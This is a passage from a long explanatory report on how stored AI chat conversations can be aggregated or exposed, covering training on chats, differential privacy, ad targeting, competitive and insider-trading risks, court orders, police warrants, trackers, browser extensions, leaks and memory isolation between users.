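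However, training on one task can damage performance on others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Dong and colleagues largely avoided this by training the student on its own responses. Training it on the teacher's responses instead made it worse at following unrelated instructions. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model and one game on a nine-square grid, which is far narrower than the range of jobs in the economy. Users also want incompatible things. For example, training on conversations with the hospital workers who disagreed about what "last year" means would push the same weights in conflicting directions.

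Poor feedback also limits this kind of training. Cursor needs large batches because its scores are noisy, even though programming is an unusually favourable field, where code either passes its tests or doesn't. Nadia's manager is unlikely to report back on whether the warning letter was fair. Without that information, a model can learn which letters managers like but not which ones solve the problem.

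Contracts may be the most immediate obstacle, because the experience that would teach a model a skilled job is mostly in business accounts, which providers generally exclude from training. Firms have good reason to want this exclusion, since a shared model could pass their employees' expertise to competitors. The customer-specific training that Denton describes gives firms some of the benefit without this risk, but then no single model learns from all the copies. The argument therefore seems strongest for programming, where users give quick feedback and some companies already train on it.

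### Protecting a message or a person

Training with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the result, gives a stronger guarantee than filtering. For each record, the software calculates the change to the weights that the record calls for, g, and shrinks it to a maximum size C:

g × min(1, C / |g|)

It then adds up the changes from a batch and adds random noise large enough to hide any one of them.

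Szep and colleagues applied this to the hospital reports, with ε between 2 and 8 and δ at 0.00001. It cut the looser count of leaked names by more than 60%, the largest reduction of the four methods they compared. With ε at 6, the strict test recovered no names. But results varied widely from run to run, training took longer and often needed larger batches, and the models sometimes repeated themselves. Teaching an already trained model to withhold personal details worked better when an attacker sampled many answers to each question. Combining the two methods made the model slightly worse at its task than using the second alone.

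An ε of 6 is also a weak guarantee in the worst case, since it would let an attacker go from 50% to 99.8% certainty that a report was in the training data. The experiment suggests that real attacks achieve far less, but it tested only some attacks.

The guarantee covers each record separately, as in the study of Gemini conversations, so it weakens quickly for someone with many conversations. To protect the whole person, the software must add up the changes from all of that person's conversations before shrinking the total to C. If there are 50 conversations, each may count for as little as a fiftieth of what it did before. There are also fewer people than conversations, so the same noise hides more of what the model could have learned.

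Even this protects accounts rather than people. Someone with two accounts gets two separate limits, which add up. Nadia appears in the accounts of her sister, her manager and her friend, so the limit for facts about her is three times as high as it would be if she appeared in only one. To give her the same protection as a user, the provider would have to find every conversation that mentions her and treat them as one record, which is the linkage she would most want to prevent.

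## Advertising, business rivals and markets

A provider can make money from conversations without training on them. Meta and OpenAI already use conversations to choose advertisements. A provider could also learn about companies that compete with each other or with the provider. The best evidence for this second use comes from older cases involving financial terminals, an online marketplace and rent-setting software.

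### Meta's assistant and Meta's ads

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to choose the ads and posts they see in its apps. In an example from Meta (2025), someone chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta adds the conversation to a much older record of what that person has posted, liked and clicked. Since June 2026, Meta can also use information that other businesses send it about people's activity to shape the assistant's replies, according to its *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026).

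Meta doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. It combines data across its apps only for accounts the user has added to the same Accounts Center, so if someone keeps WhatsApp separate, their chats with Meta AI there won't affect their ads on Instagram.

People could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to keep chats out of ad targeting was to stop using Meta AI, according to Roytburg's *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (2025). The Independent reported that Meta's new policy of using chats to target ads did not apply in the UK, South Korea or the European Union at launch. In October 2025, 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend the practice (EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s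 AI Chatbot Advertising*, 2025). Meta's privacy manager said that people already assumed the company was using their chats this way.

Excluding sensitive topics from ad targeting offers limited protection, as it does with memory. The hotel booking that hinted at diabetes was about travel.

In November, 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reported on a Japanese government review that compared Meta with three other companies. Meta confirmed that it uses adults' chats for ads. LY Corporation, which runs LINE and Yahoo! Japan, shows ads that match what the user asks its assistant and offers no way to opt out. Google said it does not use Gemini conversations to target ads, and TikTok said it does not use conversations to personalise them. All four said they do not automatically delete a user's data when the user opts out of ad targeting, and may still use it for other purposes.

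### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it was offering them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). In August the company announced that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

The ads appear below replies on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system always considers the current chat and basic context such as general location. If the user has turned on personalisation, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health or politics, in temporary chats, or in accounts it believes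 belong to under-18s.

ChatGPT users can turn off ad personalisation, exclude past chats and memory, or delete their ad data, which takes up to 30 days. People on the Free plan can also remove ads in exchange for fewer messages and features. It is less clear whether ads are personalised by default. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), listed past chats among the signals for choosing ads. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported in August that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalising ads. The default may therefore vary by country.

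A simple auction shows why a provider would want to use past chats. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends that advertisers paying by the click set a maximum bid of $3–5. It does not give the formula, but in a common version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click. The ad with the highest score wins, and its advertiser pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score.

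Suppose someone asks about sofas. A furniture shop bids $3 with a 1.6% chance of a click, giving it a score of 4.8 cents. A removal firm bids $4 with a 1% chance, giving it a score of 4 cents. The shop wins and pays $2.50 per click, so OpenAI earns an average of 4 cents each time it shows the ad. If the user mentioned a new job in another city in an earlier chat, the removal firm's chance of a click rises to 3% and its score to 12 cents. The removal firm then wins and pays $1.60 per click, so OpenAI earns an average of 4.8 cents. Combining the two conversations raises OpenAI's average income per ad shown by 20%.

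OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never shows them the chats. Advertisers may still learn something about a person who clicks, though no such leak has been documented. They can write "context hints" describing conversations where their ads would be relevant, and can add a tag to each ad's link. A lender could aim one ad at people getting divorced and another at people starting a business, with different tags. When someone clicked and applied for a loan, the lender would have their name and a clue about their conversation. The clue would often be wrong, because OpenAI treats the hints only as guidance. OpenAI also says it is building safeguards against narrow targeting.

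OpenAI offers "custom audiences", according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). In online advertising, this usually means that a platform matches an advertiser's customer list to the platform's accounts. That would link a shop's records to chat accounts, although the shop would not necessarily learn which customers matched.

### Bloomberg's reporters

Ad targeting mostly combines facts about one person. A provider whose customers are rival companies has a different opportunity, because what it learns from one may be valuable to another. Bloomberg was in this position in 2013, when it sold financial terminals to banks and also ran a news service that reported on them.

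Bloomberg's reporters could see when any of 315,000 subscribers had last logged in and which types of function they had used, such as news or messaging. They could also see information about help-desk inquiries. In an apology in Bloomberg View, the news service's editor-in-chief wrote that reporters could not see trades, messages or which securities a client had looked up.

These records could still suggest that someone had left a job. A Bloomberg reporter asked a Goldman Sachs executive whether a partner had left the bank, noting that the partner had not logged in for some time, according to a New York Post report cited in CJR's *Audit Notes* (2013). Goldman complained, and Bloomberg cut off its reporters' access.

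AP's *Bloomberg reveals safeguards for client info* reported that an outside review had traced Bloomberg journalists' access to client information to a "longstanding policy". Several journalists had used login dates to check whether traders still worked at a firm, but the reviewers found only two stories that directly used the information. Concerns had arisen two years earlier, when a television anchor mentioned terminal data on air, but executives had not acted because of confusion about who was responsible.

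Bloomberg (2013) limited journalists to the client data that any other terminal user could see. It put a central team in charge of access to restricted data and promised regular outside reviews, with the results available to clients. The records at issue did not contain clients' words, so a provider that protected only conversation text would not prevent this kind of leak.

### Amazon and its sellers

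Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also competes with them as a retailer. In November 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using the sellers' confidential data, including units ordered and shipped, revenue and visits to their offers. According to the Commission, Amazon's automated systems combined these figures, and the company could use the results to see which products sold best and adjust its own offers. It could avoid some of the usual risk of stocking a new product because other sellers had already taken it.

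Amazon disagreed with the Commission. The case ended in December 2022 with binding commitments and no finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised that for five years neither its employees nor its automated systems would use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business, including for its own brands. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach.

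In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data on individual sellers to develop competing products. Amazon replied that this would violate its internal policy.

Some AI providers compete with their customers. Anthropic sells a programming assistant, Claude Code, and has supplied models to Cursor, which makes a competing assistant. A supplier in that position could learn from customers' requests which features programmers want most. There seems to be no public evidence that any AI provider has used customers' conversations this way.

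### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on the rents and terms of their leases, and that its software pooled the data to recommend rents to all of them. Advertised rents are public, but a signed lease shows what a tenant agreed to pay and when the flat will next be empty.

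Landlords could benefit from a rival's figures without seeing them, because the software used them in its recommendations. An AI assistant that advised several competing firms on prices could have the same effect if it drew on what each had told it.

Under the settlement that the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when it calculates a recommendation. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate differences between areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor, though it did not admit wrongdoing.

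A 12-month delay would also work for AI assistants when a secret matters only for a short time, as with Marlow and Tarn's merger. It would protect a person's medical history or a manufacturing process much less.

### The financial mosaic theory

A provider could also use what it learns to trade shares. US law generally forbids trading on material non-public information obtained or used in breach of a duty. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the financial mosaic theory, an analyst may combine public facts with non-public facts that are not material, and trade on the conclusion even if it is material.

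For example, an analyst might read a manufacturer's accounts, count the lorries leaving its factory and ask a manager how many shifts the staff work. If these facts suggest that sales are rising, the analyst can buy the shares. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rules on selective disclosure in 2000, it said that a company may give an analyst an immaterial fact even if it unexpectedly completes a mosaic. The principle rewards research and helps share prices reflect how a business is doing.

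Courts judge whether an uncertain event such as a merger is material by weighing its probability against its size. Suppose a merger would raise Tarn's share price by 30%. The lawyer's question about customer contracts raised the chance of a merger to about 0.3%, which alone implies an expected gain of 0.09%. The four employees' questions together raised the chance to 90%, which implies an expected gain of 27%. Each question could therefore be judged immaterial on its own, even though the combination was very valuable.

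The theory probably would not protect a provider that traded on this conclusion. An analyst's sources usually choose to answer, whereas the four employees gave their information to a service for a different purpose. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source is fraud.

A case about pooled card payments closely resembles the situation of an AI provider. Two analysts at Capital One, a US bank, searched its customers' card transactions to estimate retailers' sales before the retailers announced them. Trading on those estimates, they turned about $147,000 into $2.8 million in three years. No single purchase would have interested an investor, and the bank's cards accounted for only a small share of each retailer's sales. A jury nevertheless found the analysts liable for insider trading in 2016, and an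 appeals court upheld the verdict.

App Annie, a company that sold estimates of how mobile apps were performing, settled a related case with the SEC in 2021. Companies had given it confidential figures for their apps after it promised to use them only in aggregated, anonymous form. According to the SEC, App Annie's staff used the actual figures to correct the estimates it sold to trading firms. App Annie paid $10 million without admitting or denying the findings.

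Both cases involved a breach of the source's trust, so the law is less certain where there is no such breach. In *O'Hagan* the Court reasoned that someone who tells the source about a plan to trade is not deceiving the source. A provider whose terms plainly allowed it to trade on conversations might therefore avoid liability under this theory, though it would probably lose its business customers. The law is also unclear about a trader who asks an assistant an ordinary question and receives an answer that, unknown to the trader, is based on confidential fragments from many insiders.

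### The Chinese Wall model

Consultants have long had to serve clients who compete with each other. David Brewer and Michael Nash turned the usual solution into a rule for computers in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). "Chinese wall" is the finance industry's term for a barrier between departments. Their model groups all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class.

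A consultant can start with any file. After that, the consultant may open file f only if, for every file g they have already opened,

company(f) = company(g) or class(f) ≠ class(g)

Suppose a consultancy advises Bank A, Bank B and an oil company. The banks form one conflict class and the oil company is alone in another. A consultant called Priya makes four requests.

| Priya's request | Decision | Reason |
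|---|---|---|
| Oil company | Yes | She has opened nothing yet |
| Bank A | Yes | Banks and oil companies are in different classes |
| Bank B | No | It competes with Bank A |
| Bank A again | Yes | She already works with this company's files |

The consultancy needs a second consultant, Tom, to serve Bank B. In general, it needs at least as many consultants as there are companies in the largest conflict class.

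This rule alone leaves a gap if Tom also advises the oil company. Priya could copy Bank A's lending plans into the oil company's file, where Tom could read them and use them for Bank B. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that consultants may write to a company's file only if they could open it under the first rule and have not read unsanitised information about any other company. Sanitised information is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. The writing rule is so strict that Priya can no longer write to either file once she has read both.

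An AI assistant can follow the model easily if its weights stay fixed and each session draws on only one company's data. Each session then starts like a new consultant who has never opened a file. The same assistant can serve both banks because neither bank's information enters its weights.

Training on all three companies' conversations removes this separation. The training program reads both banks' data, which the first rule forbids, and writes what it learns into a single set of weights. If the weights counted as part of both banks' datasets, anyone who had worked with either bank's files could not use the model. If they counted as a new file belonging to no company, Priya could question the model without asking to open Bank B's dataset, so the software that enforces the rule would not block her, even if the answer contained something the model had learned from Bank B.

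Training often sanitises the data, because most of what a model learns is general skill, but it does not do so reliably, because models can memorise passages. Disguising a company's name may also fail in a small market. If there are only two banks and a model reveals that one is closing its branches, the other bank can identify it.

### What the contracts promise

Providers address these problems mainly through contracts. Their business terms generally exclude customers' conversations from training unless the customer agrees, and OpenAI doesn't show ads on its business plans. If providers honour these contracts, Bank A's conversations cannot reach Bank B through a model trained on them. A provider that used the conversations to trade shares would be committing a breach of confidence and possibly securities fraud. Providers also have a strong commercial reason to comply, since a bank that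 caught its provider misusing its conversations would probably leave, and others would follow.

The public evidence of commercial use concerns advertising to consumers. There seems to be no public case of an AI provider making trades based on its customers' conversations or passing one client's plans to another, but such conduct would be hard for a customer to detect. Sellers on Amazon could not see which figures Amazon's retail systems used, and Bloomberg's reporters had been looking at login records since the 1990s when a complaint from Goldman ended the practice.

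A business contract also doesn't cover an employee who uses a free personal account. A company worried about rivals can ask whether the contract protects usage records as well as text, whether it forbids the provider's own product teams to study customers' conversations, and whether an outside auditor checks compliance. Bloomberg, Amazon and RealPage all had to accept some form of outside checking.

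## Who else can obtain the stored conversations

A contract between a provider and its customer does not bind judges, detectives or thieves, who may want the conversations for purposes neither side anticipated. Advertising companies and makers of browser extensions can also collect parts of a conversation while the user is still typing, without access to the provider's log.

### The New York Times and 20 million chats

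The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming in part that ChatGPT's replies infringe its copyright. That claim makes other people's conversations with ChatGPT possible evidence. The case is one of 16 similar lawsuits that a federal court in New York is handling together, according to National Law Review (2026).

In May 2025 the news organisations asked for an order to stop OpenAI deleting logs. Within days Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all logs indefinitely, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reported that District Judge Sidney Stein was not persuaded, because OpenAI had told users in its own agreement that it might retain data for legal proceedings. OpenAI says it later restored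 users' control over deletion.

The next dispute was over how many chats OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) puts the original request at 120 million and says OpenAI offered 20 million. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI then proposed to produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs, but Wang rejected this. On 7 November she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million chats.

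OpenAI (2025) replied that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people outside the lawsuit, and that the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims. On that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million chats are relevant. The plaintiffs still had some reason to want the rest, because without it they would have to trust OpenAI's search and could not calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces an article. On privacy, the Times and Wang pointed out that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in another case, regardless of relevance.

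Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* lists the three safeguards he found adequate: cutting the logs from billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and issuing a protective order that limits disclosure to outsiders. OpenAI complied, and says its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

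Removing identifying details is probably the weakest of these safeguards, since Wen and Li's models could still identify most of the people in their masked interviews. Sampling protects better against aggregation. If OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from ten billion chats, each chat had a 1 in 500 chance of being included, and the chance of including all four questions from Marlow and Tarn would be about one in 60 billion. But a single long chat can be enough to identify its author.

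The case is unfinished. In September, the US government sided with OpenAI on the training question (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). At the start of November, the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle issues without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

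The news organisations have also asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted chat logs and, for two years, hid tools that could search ChatGPT's outputs for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If such tools exist, they could presumably search for other subjects too, which would interest the police.

### A named account and a reverse search

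Police usually start with a suspect and ask for that person's account. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), for example, describes an FBI warrant to xAI for a known suspect's prompts to its assistant, Grok. In a reverse search, police start with a topic and ask the provider who discussed it.

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI became public in October 2025. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse websites, who described using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The government did not know the administrator's name, so it asked OpenAI whose account contained that text. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

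Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considered this warrant properly limited because the prompt text was distinctive enough to point to one person. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who searched for a street address could cover an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Pfefferkorn worries that a company able to find one account from a prompt can probably produce a list of accounts too. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify accounts unambiguously, which a broad reverse search would not do, but OpenAI can change that policy.

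There seems to be no public example yet of police asking an AI provider for everyone who discussed a subject. A language model could make such a search much broader than the keyword searches that police have requested from Google. A search for "merger" would miss all four employees of Marlow and Tarn, but a model asked to find everyone who seemed to know about the deal might find all four, including any who knew nothing about it.

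Demand can grow quickly once police learn what a company holds. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. OpenAI still receives few requests, but the number is rising fast. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with the latest figures from its *Trust & transparency*. Content requests are for the conversations themselves, and non-content requests are for other account data.

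| Government requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total grew about elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests. These disclosures covered 84 accounts in total, so OpenAI did not hand over thousands of people's chats in response to any single request. Anthropic reported receiving no government requests in the first half of 2025.

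The federal Stored Communications Act limits when companies may hand over users' communications. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under the Act, so police need a warrant whatever courts decide about the Constitution. The application for the OpenAI warrant cited the Act, although the agent may have copied a template. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous because it also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

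*Chatrie* weakens the argument that people give up their privacy against the government by using an ordinary phone service. Judge Stein had made a similar argument five months earlier, but in a dispute between private parties, where the Fourth Amendment ordinarily doesn't apply. No court seems to have decided whether *Chatrie* covers conversations with an AI assistant. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* calls it an open question whether the Fourth Amendment protects such chats, though the panel of lawyers it describes thought the Amendment should.

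Courts have also not decided whether any warrant for a reverse search of chats could be specific enough to be valid. The ruling on the geofence warrant's three steps may help answer this, but Pfefferkorn expects years of litigation because many lower courts read the Supreme Court's previous decision on digital searches narrowly.

A private litigant, such as a spouse in a divorce, can also send OpenAI a civil request for one person's chats. OpenAI (2026) says it notifies the user before disclosing anything, where lawful and appropriate, which gives the user a chance to object.

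### Trackers on the chat page

Many websites include trackers, software from other companies that measures visits or helps target ads. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, tested what trackers receive from nine assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI.

In May 2026 the researchers typed health questions into each assistant in Spain and recorded the data that left the browser or Android app. They compared guest, free and paid accounts, and repeated the tests after ignoring, rejecting and accepting cookies. They ran each combination only once, because pilot runs had given consistent results.

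All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in total. (They treated the tracking services of Google, Microsoft and Meta as outside organisations even on those companies' own assistants.) Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on something derived from the conversation. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, gives the details for the websites:

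- Five sent the conversation's web address to a total of nine trackers, three of them before the user had agreed to cookies.
- Three sent the conversation's title to a total of nine companies, including Meta and TikTok.
- Grok sent actual text or a screenshot to Meta and TikTok when a user shared a chat.
- ChatGPT and Claude sent a conversation's identification number to Datadog, a company that monitors software.

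A chat title leaks only a few words, but the assistant writes it to summarise the chat, so the tracker receives a fact already extracted from the conversation. The title "Customer consent after change of owner", for example, would reveal most of what mattered in the question from Tarn's lawyer.

Some of this data was sent with Meta or TikTok cookies, an Android advertising number or a hashed email address. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse, but the same address always produces the same string. An advertising company that already has the address can therefore compute the string, match it and add the conversation's title to an existing profile.

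Anyone who obtains the web address of a Grok chat can read it, because Grok's links are public by default. Claude's links open only for the account's owner unless the user shares the chat. The researchers placed test links in Grok chats and recorded 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. In May, they wrote on the project's website, LeakyLM, that there was no evidence yet that trackers had read any conversations, only that they could. xAI had not replied to the researchers, and the links were still public on 10 September.

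Rejecting cookies stopped Claude from forwarding data to eleven advertising platforms, but 80.8% of the outside services across the nine assistants stayed active, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026). The researchers found no clear difference between free and paid accounts, and did not test business plans.

Trackers can also combine information that a user has split among rival assistants. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that 13 of 25 general-purpose chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, mostly Google's and Meta's. If someone asks one assistant about a debt and another about a divorce, a tracker on both sites could receive both conversation titles.

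### Extensions that copied everything

Browser extensions can collect whole conversations. In 2025 the security firm Koi examined Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with six million Chrome users that promised to make browsing more private. An automatic update on 9 July 2025 had added code to collect conversations from ten AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

When the user opened one of these sites, the extension inserted a script that replaced the browser's normal functions for sending and receiving data. Every prompt and reply then passed through the script, which copied the text, time and conversation number to Urban VPN's servers. Encryption between the browser and the provider did not prevent this, because the script read the text inside the browser. The copying continued even with the VPN switched off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

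Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the publisher. Together the eight had over eight million users, though some may not have used an AI assistant. The publisher, which is affiliated with the data broker BiScience, said in its privacy policy that it disclosed AI prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". Google had given Urban VPN Proxy a "Featured" badge, which requires a review by Google staff.

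A data broker may be better able to aggregate data than any one provider, because it gets a user's conversations with several assistants, along with a browsing history that can help identify the user.

### An open database

A security researcher who goes by Harry found that outsiders could easily access the database of Chat & Ask AI, an app that claims more than 50 million users, because of how its maker, Codeway, had set it up. The app is a "wrapper", which passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and keeps its own copy. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that Harry could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and had analysed a sample of a million.

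The files held each user's complete chat history with the time of each chat. Some users had asked about suicide or how to make methamphetamine.

Codeway fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it on 20 January 2026, but Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* notes that it is difficult to know whether anyone else had copied the data first. Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same kind of fault in 103, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Choosing Claude or ChatGPT for its maker's security would not have protected a user here, because the exposed copy belonged to Codeway.

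### What keeping less would prevent

Like intelligence agencies, providers can limit how long they keep conversations and practise data minimisation, which for a provider includes collecting less. They can also let users delete chats sooner. How well these measures work depends heavily on who is trying to obtain the conversations.

| Who wants the conversations | Retention limits and deletion | Data minimisation |
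|---|---|---|
| Litigant | Work until a court orders the provider to preserve its records | Leaves less to preserve |
| Police | Remove old chats but not recent ones | Works best if the provider never holds readable text |
| Tracker | Do not affect what the site has already sent | Works if the provider removes trackers or withholds titles and links |
| Browser extension | No effect | No effect, unless the user types less |
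| Intruder | Limit what one break-in can yield | Makes stolen records less useful |

How long a provider keeps conversations matters most when the threat is an intruder. If conversations arrive at a steady rate, the amount stored is proportional to how long they are kept. Anthropic's five-year period for users who allow training therefore leaves about 60 times as much to steal as its 30-day period for those who don't. Even the shorter period would not protect Marlow and Tarn, whose employees asked all four questions within two weeks.

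Deletion protects users less reliably against a litigant, as Wang's preservation order showed. OpenAI completed 739,248 of the 751,976 deletion requests it received in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), but an order like hers can suspend deletion for everyone. A provider that starts deleting only after someone sues also risks penalties for destroying evidence. Adopting a short retention limit beforehand is safer, although the provider loses material for training and for investigating abuse, and users lose old chats they may want.

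In July 2025 Google moved its location records from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for those records. Police can still seek a warrant for a suspect's phone, but they have to know whose phone to search. An AI provider could also store chat histories on users' devices, though its servers would still have to process each message.

Nadia has no chats to delete. Her sister can delete her own chats, but the manager's and the friend's will remain until they delete them or the provider's retention period ends.

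## Keeping users and sessions apart

Deleting chats leaves less for anyone to combine later. Isolation is meant to keep chats apart while the provider still holds them. It includes any arrangement that stops information from one session or user from reaching another session, another user or the provider. Providers usually promise that one user can't read another's conversations, but that promise doesn't cover what a stranger might learn indirectly, such as from how quickly the assistant replies.

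### Non-interference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter standard, called non-interference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One user does not interfere with another if nothing the first does changes what the second can observe. Let h be any history of what all the users have done, and let h∖u be the same history with user u's actions deleted. User u does not interfere with user v if, for every h,

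view_v(h) = view_v(h∖u)

An assistant's replies are partly random, so "equal" here means that every possible view has the same probability in both cases. This amounts to differential privacy with ε = δ = 0, applied to everything u has ever typed.

Suppose u is the lawyer at Tarn and v is a reporter who uses the same assistant. Imagine running the fortnight before the merger twice, with and without the lawyer's question about customer contracts. If the replies, error messages and waiting times the reporter gets have the same probabilities both times, the reporter can learn nothing about the lawyer from the assistant, even by analysing them with a very capable model.

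The table applies this test to four arrangements, assuming that the software works as intended.

| Arrangement | Between two users | Between two sessions of one user |
|---|---|---|
| Account memory | Passes | Fails |
| Shared memory | Fails | Fails |
| Common weights that stay fixed | Pass | Pass |
| Common weights trained on conversations | Fail | Fail |

Account memory does not keep one person's sessions apart, because it is meant to carry facts from one to the next. Shared memory is meant to do the same between colleagues, which is why the hospital worker's answer depended on someone else's definition of "last year". Fixed weights carry nothing between sessions, even though everyone uses them, because the provider set them before any of the sessions began. If the provider then trains the model on those sessions, each user's chats help determine everyone's later replies. Training with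 differential privacy makes that influence small but does not remove it.

No busy service meets the condition literally, because heavy use slows replies for everyone. A delay caused by a million strangers reveals only that the service is busy, so in practice engineers have to decide which observations matter. The condition also does not limit the provider, which could satisfy it for every pair of users and still read all their conversations.

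### From a promise to a separate machine

Four common mechanisms keep users apart. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, and a provider can combine them.

| Mechanism | What keeps users apart | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual promise | Staff and software follow a rule | Somebody breaks or misreads the rule |
| User-identifier filter on a common store | Each search returns only records with the right identifier | One search lacks the filter |
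| Separate store for each user | A search can reach only one user's records | The software opens the wrong store |
| Separate process or cache | Users do not share working memory either | The hardware, or the software that divides it, has a fault |

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, surveyed how ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0 isolate memories. ChatGPT and Claude attach each memory to one account, and ChatGPT's business workspaces add a boundary around the organisation. Mem0 is memory software that developers add to their own assistants. It puts everyone's memories in the same physical databases and filters them by up to four identifiers (user, agent, session and app). The survey relied on the companies' own documentation and does not establish whether ChatGPT and Claude keep each account's memories in a separate store or filter a shared one.

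The difference matters because every search must include a correct filter. Vectorize's *Per-User Memory for AI Products* (2026) recommends separate stores wherever a leak would be a bug, and filters for material that users sometimes want to search together, such as several projects. Vectorize sells memory software with separate stores, so it has an interest in this advice, but a fault in another product supports it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that was meant to stop AI agents with a low trust level from reading other groups' records. When an agent requested a record by its identification number, the software checked only that the record belonged to the same customer, even though it had already identified the agent. The developers fixed the fault on 31 May 2026, and 36 further attempts to exploit it all failed.

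In *MemLeak* (2026), Mudgal and colleagues studied what happens when a search covers everyone's memories at once. If the software ranks notes only by how well they match a question, the best match may belong to somebody else. According to Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, any one of three fixes blocked this leak in tests with invented users:

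- dividing the store by user
- filtering the search by owner
- checking who owns the retrieved text before the model receives it

With the last fix, the software might fetch the ten closest notes from all users, discard other people's, and have none left for the user, even when their own account contains a useful note. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites a more basic objection, that the structure of such designs exposes unauthorised text to part of the system. Full separation can take more storage when people share some records. In one comparison in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), giving each role its own search index took 1.5 times the storage of a common index, because records that several roles could read had to be copied.

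### Notes that a user never receives

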